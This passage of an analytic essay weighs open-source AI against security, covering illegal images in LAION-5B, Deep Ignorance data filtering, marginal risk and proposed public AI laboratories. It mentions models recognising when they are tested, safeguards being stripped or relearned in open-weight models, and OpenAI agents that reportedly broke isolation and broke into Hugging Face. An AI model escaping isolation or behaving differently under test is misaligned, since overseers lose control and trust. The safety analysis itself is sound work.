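Any of these claims can be false even if the other three are true. A dataset can be public for years without anyone examining the part that matters, because the work is dull, expensive or illegal. Many people can examine a model and still miss a fault, since its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like program code. A good repair may never reach the people who downloaded the old version. Even a thoroughly inspected and repaired model may help criminals more than it helps their victims.

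Ordinary software has had such failures too. Hahn mentions Log4j, a free logging component used in a huge number of programs. A severe flaw had been in its public code for about eight years when it became widely known in December 2021. Hahn also notes that some open-source projects depend on a few maintainers and collapse when those maintainers leave or run out of money.

### A model that checks other models

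People can't read a model's weights, but Jitsev told Hahn that work on open foundation models would lead to an AI safety model that would analyse other models, check them against safety criteria and detect threats in time. He expected it to rely on pattern recognition, as image-recognition systems do.

A company could use such a checker privately, so the idea is a reason to publish models only if outsiders are to run the check themselves. They would then need access to the model. If the checker is public, though, someone building a harmful model could keep adjusting it until it passed.

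Before LAION released its LAION-5B dataset, its volunteers used a machine learning model and a list of keywords to look for illegal pictures, but this filter missed some of the worst ones.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies harm caused by technology, reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The case is a good test of the argument for open scrutiny because LAION had published the data and outside researchers found a serious fault in it.

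404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* cites public chat messages showing that LAION's leaders knew as early as 2021 that its dataset might contain child abuse images. One reply in the chat, quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of the story, was that they had tried to remove such images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April.

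Nobody had counted them, though. Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), an interview with the Observatory's chief technologist, David Thiel, gives a good reason. It is illegal to search for child abuse images, and anyone who comes across one has to report it. Almost nobody is allowed to look at these images, so publishing a dataset does little to increase scrutiny of them.

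The investigation began when an outsider found suspicious entries, couldn't get anyone to act, and took them to Stanford. The entries matched no known abuse image, but they prompted Thiel's team to start a systematic search in September 2023.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION's data. The team started with entries that LAION's own filter had rated most likely to be explicit and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, then checked the matches.

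Next, the team looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones and ran hundreds of thousands of them through PhotoDNA too. To find uncatalogued images, it used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the strongest results to the Canadian Centre. It also compared the fingerprints in LAION's index with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The researchers never viewed the abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

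The researchers found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that they examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset. The confirmed count can't be scaled up to the whole dataset, because the team deliberately picked the most suspicious entries. They still thought the figure was probably "a significant undercount". About 30% of the addresses they checked no longer worked, and Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what they had found.

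Thiel told Hendrix that his team could do this only because LAION had been open about its training material. He suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees and wanted their makers to let outsiders audit the data. LAION may therefore look worse than its closed competitors partly because it was easier to check.

However, the team needed more than an open dataset. It relied on PhotoDNA, which belongs to Microsoft, and on lists of known images that child protection organisations share with selected partners. A volunteer with the dataset but none of these contacts couldn't have done the work legally.

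### Withdrawal and repair

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. In its statement, LAION (2023) stressed that the dataset contained only links, that LAION had used "rigorous filters" before releasing it, and that it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse images online.

Thiel was less impressed by the filters. He said LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child safety organisation. He thought some of the filters' keywords made little sense, because people who post such images don't label them with legal terms.

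LAION (2024) complained in its announcement of the repaired dataset that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn a developer first so that it can fix the flaw before criminals hear of it. The complaint seems fair, since an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner.

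Repairing the dataset was hard because anyone could compare the old version with a cleaned one and find the deleted links to child abuse images. Thiel had at first imagined deleting those links and publishing the rest.

LAION compared fingerprints of its own pictures with 16.2 million fingerprints of known images, 14 million from the Canadian Centre and 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, so nobody had to open a suspicious link. It already had fingerprints of its own pictures because of earlier outside scrutiny. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how someone could corrupt a dataset of web links by replacing the pictures at the listed addresses, and LAION fingerprinted the originals so that users could detect a swap.

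The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British list 18 and another list from Stanford 1,714. LAION removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. That is fewer than the 2,861 total matches, presumably because some links appeared on more than one list. LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time to hide which links had matched. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information, though LAION could confirm the problem in only some of them.

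The new version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal, and has 5.5 billion pairs. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it.

LAION's count of 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, which it called a strict upper bound, covers only images its partners already knew about. The fingerprints it used match only exact copies, so they would miss a picture that had been cropped or recompressed. The wider removal probably caught some of the rest, but nobody knows how many. LAION concluded that the best automatic filters are not reliable enough without lists from expert organisations, a useful lesson for anyone building Jitsev's checking model.

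### The copies nobody could recall

LAION asked everyone who still had the old dataset to delete it or switch to the new one, but could not make them do so. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority holds the data. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* noted that everyone who had downloaded LAION-5B had links to abuse images.

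Thiel thought most of the harm came from the trained models, and deleting a picture from a dataset doesn't change the weights of a model that has already learned from it. He estimated that people had built thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model trained on LAION's data. He knew of at least five incidents within a couple of months in which people had apparently used such variants to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

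Stanford wanted websites to stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms" could do this. The company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but this did not affect copies people already had.

Even a perfect recall of the dataset might not have prevented the abuse. Stanford's report, as 404 Media quotes it, says the illegal images probably had some influence on the model, but a model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Removing the illegal images would have left that ability in place. Thiel therefore suggested removing either all explicit material or all pictures of children from a dataset.

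He also noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were better but that their makers disclosed less about the training. If developers conclude from LAION's experience that publishing data leads to scandal, the successful scrutiny of LAION's data will have made future scrutiny harder.

The case supports LAION's claim that outsiders find faults the maker missed. It also shows that faulty copies can exist for years alongside a repaired version.

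### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that nobody can recall a language model's weights once they are published, and that people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. It also reports that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability before release. A company that discovers one later in a closed model can add a filter or shut the model off, but a developer who has published the weights cannot do this to copies that others have downloaded.

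Developers of open models therefore have a strong reason to fix problems before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing biology that might help someone make a weapon from the training data, so that the model never learned it. They tested the model's knowledge with a harmless substitute, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related topics.

Their filter started with a list of suspicious terms, which they compiled with the help of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. The milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to pick out the harmless documents from the rest and keep them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing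 power that went into training the model.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, including one on unfiltered data for comparison. On questions where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge.

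O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on related biology papers. Filtering still hindered relearning after 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added to finished models had usually failed within several hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

The result has some important limits:

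- **More training might still succeed.** O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good material than finding computing power. The harmless substitute data and tests alone had cost their makers more than $200,000.
- **The model can use what someone shows it.** A filtered model answered well when the relevant passage was in front of it, for example because a search tool had found it. This matters less than it seems to, since a person with that search tool could read the passage without the model. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination they tried survived every attack.
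- **Filtering doesn't prevent bad behaviour in general.** It seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Other teams have had little success using it to stop models from producing insults or going along with harmful requests.
- **The models were small.** They handled only text, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. Nobody knows from this experiment how well the method works on a frontier model.

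The team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would work even better than teaching them none. It didn't, and in some cases the models' scores on the dangerous topics went up.

Filtering partly conflicts with LAION's idea of open source, which includes publishing the training data. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, but not the documents the filter caught. LAION could not publish a list of the links it had removed. In both cases, full openness would have helped people find the most dangerous data.

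### Findings that needed open weights

*Deep Ignorance* is also evidence for the scrutiny argument. The team used a public dataset, so they could train the same model with and without the suspicious documents and compare the results. Outsiders could not have done most of this work on a closed model, because the company keeps its training data private.

The researchers also interfered with the signals inside a model while it was answering. This brought back many correct answers on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions where the model had to judge each answer separately. They suspect that the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology. For instance, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among four answers. Anyone relying on that test alone could have badly overestimated how much a model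 knew.

Open weights also let O'Brien and colleagues check other people's safety claims. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, had done best in an earlier comparison of safeguards. The team found that even harmless further training quickly weakened it, which matters to any company that adapts such a model to its own work. They also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and these did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered models.

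Closed developers have also said that they filter their data, but outsiders have to take this on trust. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured success.

Other researchers agree that open models are useful for this kind of work. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 gave independent safety researchers a near-frontier model to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of open weights, along with spreading power and avoiding single points of failure, but warns of misuse that nobody can monitor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the same trade-off and adds that researchers know less about defending open models than closed ones. It is also hard to find out where open models have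 spread and how people use them.

Much of the knowledge gained from open models applies to closed ones too. A company could filter its private training data as O'Brien and colleagues did. So the public benefits from some good open models to study, even if it mostly uses closed ones. This is a weaker conclusion than LAION's, because a 6.9-billion-parameter model was enough for *Deep Ignorance*. The case for opening the most capable models depends on how many problems appear only in them.

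### The magic wand and the computer virus

Schuhmann compared AI to a magic wand and expected the majority to use it for "public security". He told Smith that the debate comes down to one's view of human nature, and his argument relies on the belief that most people mean well.

As a precedent, he pointed to the 1990s, when people feared that computer viruses would overwhelm the internet. The viruses didn't, he said, because most users have a strong interest in keeping the internet safe.

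Good intentions were only part of the reason. Defenders of computers also have a big practical advantage because a company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A virus can do damage before the fix arrives, but people can usually restore their files or replace the infected machines.

Other kinds of harm work differently. If a million people download a model and 99.99% of them mean well, that still leaves 100 who don't. An internet company can probably cope with 100 more people sending spam. But if the model could help make a biological weapon, one capable person might be enough, and nobody can make everyone immune overnight. Whether openness makes AI safer therefore depends mainly on how quickly and cheaply defenders can respond to a given kind of attack, and little on human nature.

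In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, published the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict licensing of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to the models. He believed society could defend itself better if many people had that access, and he wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of who may develop it.

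In September, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues took a more cautious view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open source had brought large benefits, but thought some models in the near future might be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Developers could seek the same benefits in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access. They also doubted the comparison with software, where publishing a flaw usually helps because someone can fix it quickly.

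Howard disagreed with Seger's group more about what should happen with later models than about the models of 2023. By the end of 2024, open-weight models had surpassed the original GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe. This gives Howard some support but doesn't refute Seger's group, which was worried about more capable systems.

### Attackers with open models

Cyberattacks provide the best recent evidence on who gains from open models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency saw attackers becoming faster and more persistent at lower cost. The agency attributed this largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

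The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers, so some of the attackers were using closed models. The NCSC did not say how many used each kind. A company can close any reseller account it finds, but nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model.

The hacking software is an example of a defensive tool that helped attackers. Its developers wrote it for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems to find weak points, but criminals used it on systems they had no permission to test.

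The NCSC also gave reasons not to panic. None of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Established security practices still worked, but organisations that neglected them had less room for error.

Defenders have also gained a great deal. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was "enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him on technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At that point, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

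Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses, as the later warning suggests. Finding flaws faster mainly helps organisations that install the fixes. Horne still thought an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was possible over the following months.

This evidence is about AI in general, so it can't show whether open models helped defenders more than attackers. It does show that the larger number of well-meaning users Schuhmann expected does not guarantee safety. Even after the Linux developers fix a flaw, an attacker can still exploit it at any organisation that has not installed the update.

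### Marginal risk

An attacker who uses an open model might have used something else if that model had never come out. Researchers therefore try to estimate a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks of some kind in a year, and would carry out 103 if a certain model were available. The model's marginal risk is the three additional attacks. Counting every attack that involved the model could give a much higher number, because criminals might use it in attacks they would otherwise have carried out with other tools.

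An open model can add to harm without giving anyone a new ability. Attackers could already do everything the NCSC warned about, for example, but could now do it faster and at lower cost. An assessment of new abilities alone would have missed the increase in harm.

Size is not a reliable guide to marginal risk either. Thiel told Hendrix that a model's computing power is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. Generating explicit images with Stable Diffusion takes very little computing power, and people can adapt the model at home. Compute thresholds such as those in the EU AI Act were not designed to cover such models.

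The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to monitor the risks better and be able to act as models improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

OpenAI faced a harder case before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge and troubleshooting skills for biology laboratory work. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

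On this test, gpt-oss-120b added little beyond the Chinese models that anyone could already download. It also seemed to add little beyond OpenAI's closed model, but that comparison is misleading because OpenAI can monitor how people use the closed model and refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add to what people could do in biology, and the company went ahead with it.

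Each developer can make the same argument about the one before it. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If every new open model makes some kind of attack 3% more common than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the number of attacks has grown by

1.03^10 − 1 ≈ 34%.

One remedy is to measure every release against the same fixed starting point as well as against the latest rival. That requires developers to run comparable tests, which they don't yet do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries. The tests also have to cover what a model can do after tampering. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends assessing open models under deliberate, malicious retraining, since a score from the untouched version may not reflect what people will do with the copies.

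## Can a facility be both open and secure?

Testing how dangerous a model becomes after malicious retraining requires making the dangerous version first. In LAION's petition, Schuhmann and colleagues planned for such work by asking for AI safety laboratories with "well-defined security levels, akin to those used in biological research labs", where renowned experts would carry out "high-risk developments" under rules set by democratic institutions.

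LAION also wanted the facility's models to be open source and its safety research to be available to "society at large". Laboratories have security levels to keep some of their contents inside, but anyone can download an open-source model. LAION could have had both openness and security only as long as no model was too dangerous to release. The petition doesn't specify who would decide that, or by what test.

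The closest thing to a test for withholding models is the phrase "broad scientific consensus", which is used to choose research topics. The laboratories were to study developments that scientists broadly agreed would predictably harm society. As a rule for withholding models, the phrase would be very weak, because scientists as eminent as Bengio and LeCun disagreed even about the pause letter. Most models would be released if withholding one required consensus. LAION used the same phrase in its April letter to pick the systems that researchers should test in a sandbox, again without saying what should happen to a system that failed.

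Tarkowski, writing for Open Future, thought LAION had an answer. OpenAI had given up open source, ostensibly over security and responsible use, whereas LAION wanted elected institutions to ensure responsible use. Those institutions could decide whether to publish a model, but once it was public, they would have no more control over it than anyone else.

### How biological security levels work

Many countries sort biology laboratories into four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 is for microbes such as salmonella, which cause illnesses that doctors can usually treat. Staff restrict access to the room and use a ventilated cabinet for any step that might spray droplets into the air. Level 3 covers microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, including the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Air flows into the lab, and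 staff pass through two sets of doors. At level 4, scientists studying viruses such as Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply or reach into sealed cabinets through built-in gloves.

Biologists choose a biosafety level by considering how easily the microbe spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists and what they plan to do with the microbe. An experiment that produces a fine spray may need a higher level than a routine test on the same microbe.

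Much of this would suit an AI laboratory. Most research could go on in the open, with expensive precautions for a few projects, and staff could move a project to a stricter level if they found something alarming. Physical isolation would also help. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they still communicated and reached outside systems. This would have been much harder on machines with no outside connection.

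Choosing the right level would be harder than in biology. Biologists usually know which microbe they are about to handle, while AI developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it, and they may miss some of its capabilities. The laboratory would have to take precautions against the most capable model that a training run might plausibly produce.

### A virus and a file

The comparison with a biological laboratory is even weaker when something is stolen. Someone who steals a virus has to keep it alive, grow more of it and find a way to spread it, while a model's weights are a file that a thief can simply copy. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so the laboratory may never notice the theft. Running such a large model takes several expensive accelerators, but a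 thief can rent them.

Biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents. Security levels for model weights are better defined by the thieves they should stop, as in the five-level scale from the American think tank RAND. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) adopted this scale in its plan for a European facility. Level 1 should stop amateurs who can spend about $1,000. Level 3 should stop criminal groups or disloyal employees with about $1 million. Level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the world's best hacking organisations, with budgets of about $1 billion.

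Neither scale covers publication. In 2005, American scientists working in a high-security laboratory rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The laboratory's precautions kept the virus in the building, but they did not restrict its full genetic sequence, which became public the same month.

Biologists have a separate advisory procedure for such cases. In 2011, a US government board advised two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The following year, it supported publishing revised versions. LAION borrowed biology's security levels but did not propose a similar board.

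### One dangerous model, three rules

Suppose the facility trains a model that it plans to publish. In the secured laboratory, staff find that it helps substantially with attacks on the control systems of power grids, so that a small group of criminals could now do what used to take an intelligence service. Grid operators need 18 months to replace or protect the vulnerable equipment. Sooner or later, somebody else will publish an equally capable open model. The danger is greatest while anyone can download this ability and the grids are still vulnerable:

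months of exposure = R − min(D, L),

where R is the time the repairs take, D is the facility's delay before release and L is the time until somebody else releases such a model. A negative result means no exposure.

| Release rule | Another open model after 6 months | Another open model after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 18 months | 18 months |
| Release once the repairs are finished | 12 months | None |
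| Never release above a risk threshold | 12 months | None |

Releasing every model would fully meet LAION's demand for open source. No official could withhold a model to please a minister or a company, and engineers at the grid operators could use the models to look for weak points in their own systems. But they would still have to replace the vulnerable equipment, and having more people study the problem wouldn't speed that up much. The security levels would achieve very little, because the laboratory would contain each model only until its release.

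Many security researchers already work this way, giving a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. LAION itself accepted an eight-month delay while it repaired its dataset.

The wait would sacrifice the speed and some of the transparency that the petition seeks. Researchers and small firms would get the model a year and a half late, when it might be far behind the companies' newest models. Staff would have to warn hundreds of grid operators and equipment makers without telling the public, and a leak becomes more likely as more people know. Somebody would also have to declare the repairs finished, and some operators might never finish them. The wait could then become permanent unless the facility set a deadline, which would mean publishing a model that its staff knew to be dangerous.

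Staff could instead try to repair the model by retraining it without the relevant material. O'Brien and colleagues had good results filtering out precise biological facts. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, which relies on general programming skill, one of the main things people want from a model.

In the table, a permanent ban above a risk threshold does no better than waiting for repairs. It helps more only if the repairs are impossible or many operators never make them. It also gives up the most of what the petition sought. Outside researchers would get at best an account on the facility's servers, the kind of access LAION wanted to replace, and small firms couldn't keep the weights in-house. As models improved, more of the facility's best work would fall above the threshold, and LAION's open alternative would again lag behind the companies' models.

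Waiting for repairs therefore fits the petition best, provided somebody has the authority to extend the wait. But if a similar open model is only six months away, the wait prevents just a third of the exposure. Six months is realistic if a leading company reaches the same ability at about the same time as the facility, since open-weight models were about six months behind closed ones in hacking in 2026. Because one careful laboratory can't do much about an ability that others will soon release, people who want a closed facility have good reason to want a limit on other developers too.

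### Closed facilities and a ban on rivals

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists two such proposals from 2023 under the label "CERN for AI". Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, made the earlier one in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the Financial Times about two weeks after LAION opened its petition. He described an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would try to build AI far more capable than people. Any other attempt to build it would be illegal, and a system could leave the island for commercial use only once it was provably safe. According to Chatham House, Hogarth, like LAION, wanted research that was not driven by profit.

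*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) develops a similar idea in more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. A treaty would make MAGIC the only organisation allowed to train models above a limit on computing power. Member states would have cloud providers block larger training runs elsewhere and control exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out of the treaty.

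The limit they suggested was 10^24 operations. Models of GPT-4's generation took around 2 × 10^25, or

2 × 10^25 / 10^24 = 20

times as much. MAGIC would therefore have gone much further than the pause letter. It would have made LAION's open copy of GPT-4 illegal, and even the far more efficient DeepSeek-V3 would have been about three times over the limit.

MAGIC's staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work in separate groups and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. They would start with models at about GPT-4's level, look for designs they could prove safe, and move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments.

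Hausenloy and colleagues also give a reason not to publish safety research, one that LAION's petition doesn't consider. One way to make AI safer is to get the same ability out of a smaller model that is easier to understand. But someone who applied that technique to the largest models could make them much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger's group, warns that joint safety research could spread technology with harmful uses and recommends careful limits on membership.

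*Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, promises "democratic oversight" through MAGIC, but with this much secrecy, voters would have to trust their governments' word about models that no outsider could examine. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single institution could slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches, but they don't address whether countries would agree to the ban.

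Some people in the industry are sympathetic to a joint effort. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if all the other big companies took part. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying he had always hoped developers would work together scientifically as AGI came close.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, suggests starting with a small coalition of companies and countries that would build highly secure chips and data centres together and agree on a plan for safely developing more capable AI. The coalition could start before any global agreement, but until it grew, it would have no control over developers outside it.

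### Facilities that compete with the companies

In 2024, Baldi's *The Need for New “AI Telescopes”* called for the largest data centre on Earth, which permanent staff and thousands of academic laboratories would use to build the most powerful AI systems and study their safety. He preferred a project shared among democratic countries but thought that national security might favour a purely American one. He expected academic scientists to compete directly with industry and wanted industry to contribute knowledge and hardware, so he didn't ask companies to stop. He left open whether the facility should deploy its models outside research.

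Having thousands of participants would be good for science but bad for secrecy. If 1,000 laboratories each held a copy of the weights, and each had a 0.1% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The facility could greatly reduce this risk by keeping the weights and letting the laboratories run their experiments remotely, but Baldi doesn't discuss this. Chatham House points to a similar problem with testing companies' models at a central institution. The testers may need to copy a model, which could spread it before they finish.

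Of these plans, *Building CERN for AI* (January 2025) makes the most detailed attempt to combine openness with security. It comes from the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, and builds on the 2024 report by Juijn and colleagues, who work there. Most research would take place in an open tier at RAND's security levels 1 and 2. Work that criminals or hostile states could exploit would go into an upper tier at levels 3 and 4. Those levels would not reliably stop a major state that made stealing the weights a top priority, and Juijn and colleagues accept that the facility might later need level 5.

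The facility would publish its models as open source at first. If a more capable model posed too great a risk, the facility would license the weights to approved companies instead. If the risk was extreme, it would keep the weights and run the model for customers on its own servers.

Under the plan, the facility's leaders and an expert board would also write a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and political representatives of the member countries would approve it. LAION's petition has no such procedure. The thresholds don't exist yet, and the think tank would build on the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The public facility is meant to make Europe less dependent on American companies, but it would start with their ideas of what is dangerous.

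Money could also influence the decision. Licences would bring in revenue, and the think tank expects that running the most dangerous models for customers could earn more than the research programmes cost. An open model earns nothing directly. A director facing a budget shortfall might therefore be tempted to judge a model too dangerous to publish.

| Design | Who may enter | What it would publish | Must other frontier work stop? |
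|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's petition, 2023 | Researchers and institutions worldwide; selected experts in the safety laboratories | Models, training data and safety research | No |
| Hogarth's island, 2023 | Experts working inside the facility | No system for commercial use until it is provably safe | Yes |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Vetted staff, mostly from member countries | Vetted research; scientific benefits for members | Yes, above 10^24 operations |
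| Baldi, 2024 | Permanent staff and thousands of academic laboratories | Undecided | No |
| International Center for Future Generations, 2025 | Full members (at first the EU and close partners) in both tiers; others in the lower tier | Open models at first; licensed or hosted ones as the risk rises | No |

### Bengio's network of public laboratories

Like LAION, Bengio wants governments to fund AI laboratories outside the big companies. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, coordinated by an umbrella organisation. The laboratories' only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals.

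Bengio would keep the laboratories' defensive methods secret, because criminals or a rogue AI could plan around a defence they had read about. He would also keep secret any discoveries that make AI more capable. In comments to a US advisory committee, he described this as classified research that the laboratories would share only within their network. They would pass on safe and useful applications, such as those in medicine, to universities and companies.

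Cryptographers have good reasons to distrust that much secrecy. They assume attackers know how a cipher works, and publish their designs so that other experts can find weaknesses before anyone relies on them. Some defences against AI would probably benefit from the same scrutiny. Others, such as a hidden test for deception, might stop working once a model had been exposed to descriptions of them.

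Bengio shares LAION's fear of concentrated power. He warned that licensing rules and limits on open source could give "dangerously excessive power" to whoever controls the few laboratories still working on the strongest systems. He therefore wants several laboratories with comparable AI, so that the others could respond if one country stopped being a democracy or one laboratory lost control of a system. But each additional laboratory is another place where someone could steal the weights.

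In July 2024, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that openly releasing the models of the time plausibly did more good than harm, because university researchers could study them and they didn't yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He wanted democratically chosen governments, not company chiefs, to decide whether later models could be released openly.

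He compared the choice to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and implied that the answer was obvious. Scientists did publish the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which suggests that the answer isn't obvious. But model weights are easier to misuse than a sequence, because turning a sequence into a virus takes a laboratory and years of scientific training, while a downloaded model can run on rented chips within hours.

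Bengio also suggested letting trustworthy researchers examine the code of powerful systems under technical controls that stop them from taking it with them. This would preserve some of the outside scrutiny LAION wanted, though it wouldn't help small firms that want to run their own models.

Elected governments can misjudge a model too. If they wrongly withhold it, they can still release it later, but they can't take it back once it is released. LAION's overseers could have allowed for this by requiring more votes to release a high-risk model than to withhold it.

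## What governments took up

No government is known to have answered LAION's petition. openPetition lists it as failed because LAION did not hand it in. But the same page gives a submission date of 1 June 2023. LAION may have planned to submit it then, or may have sent somebody an early version. LAION is not known to have made any statement about a handover.

The petition's "failed" status means that LAION did not hand in the signatures, not that a government decided against it. Handing them in would not have obliged anyone to reply, because openPetition is a private platform. EU residents have a treaty right to petition the European Parliament, but they must file the petition with Parliament itself.

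Less than two years after LAION opened its petition, the EU announced several machines of the size LAION had wanted, so the petition's formal outcome is a poor guide to whether the idea caught on.

### Gigafactories

On 11 February 2025, at a summit in Paris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories". She called the plan a public-private partnership, "akin to a CERN for AI", that would let all European scientists and companies develop very large models. According to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the plan was for four sites, each with around 100,000 latest-generation chips.

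The legal basis followed in January 2026 with Regulation 2026/150, which extended the work of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and other European countries buy supercomputers together. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) invited companies to bid for up to seven sites of two sizes.

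| | Medium sites (lot 1) | Large sites (lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
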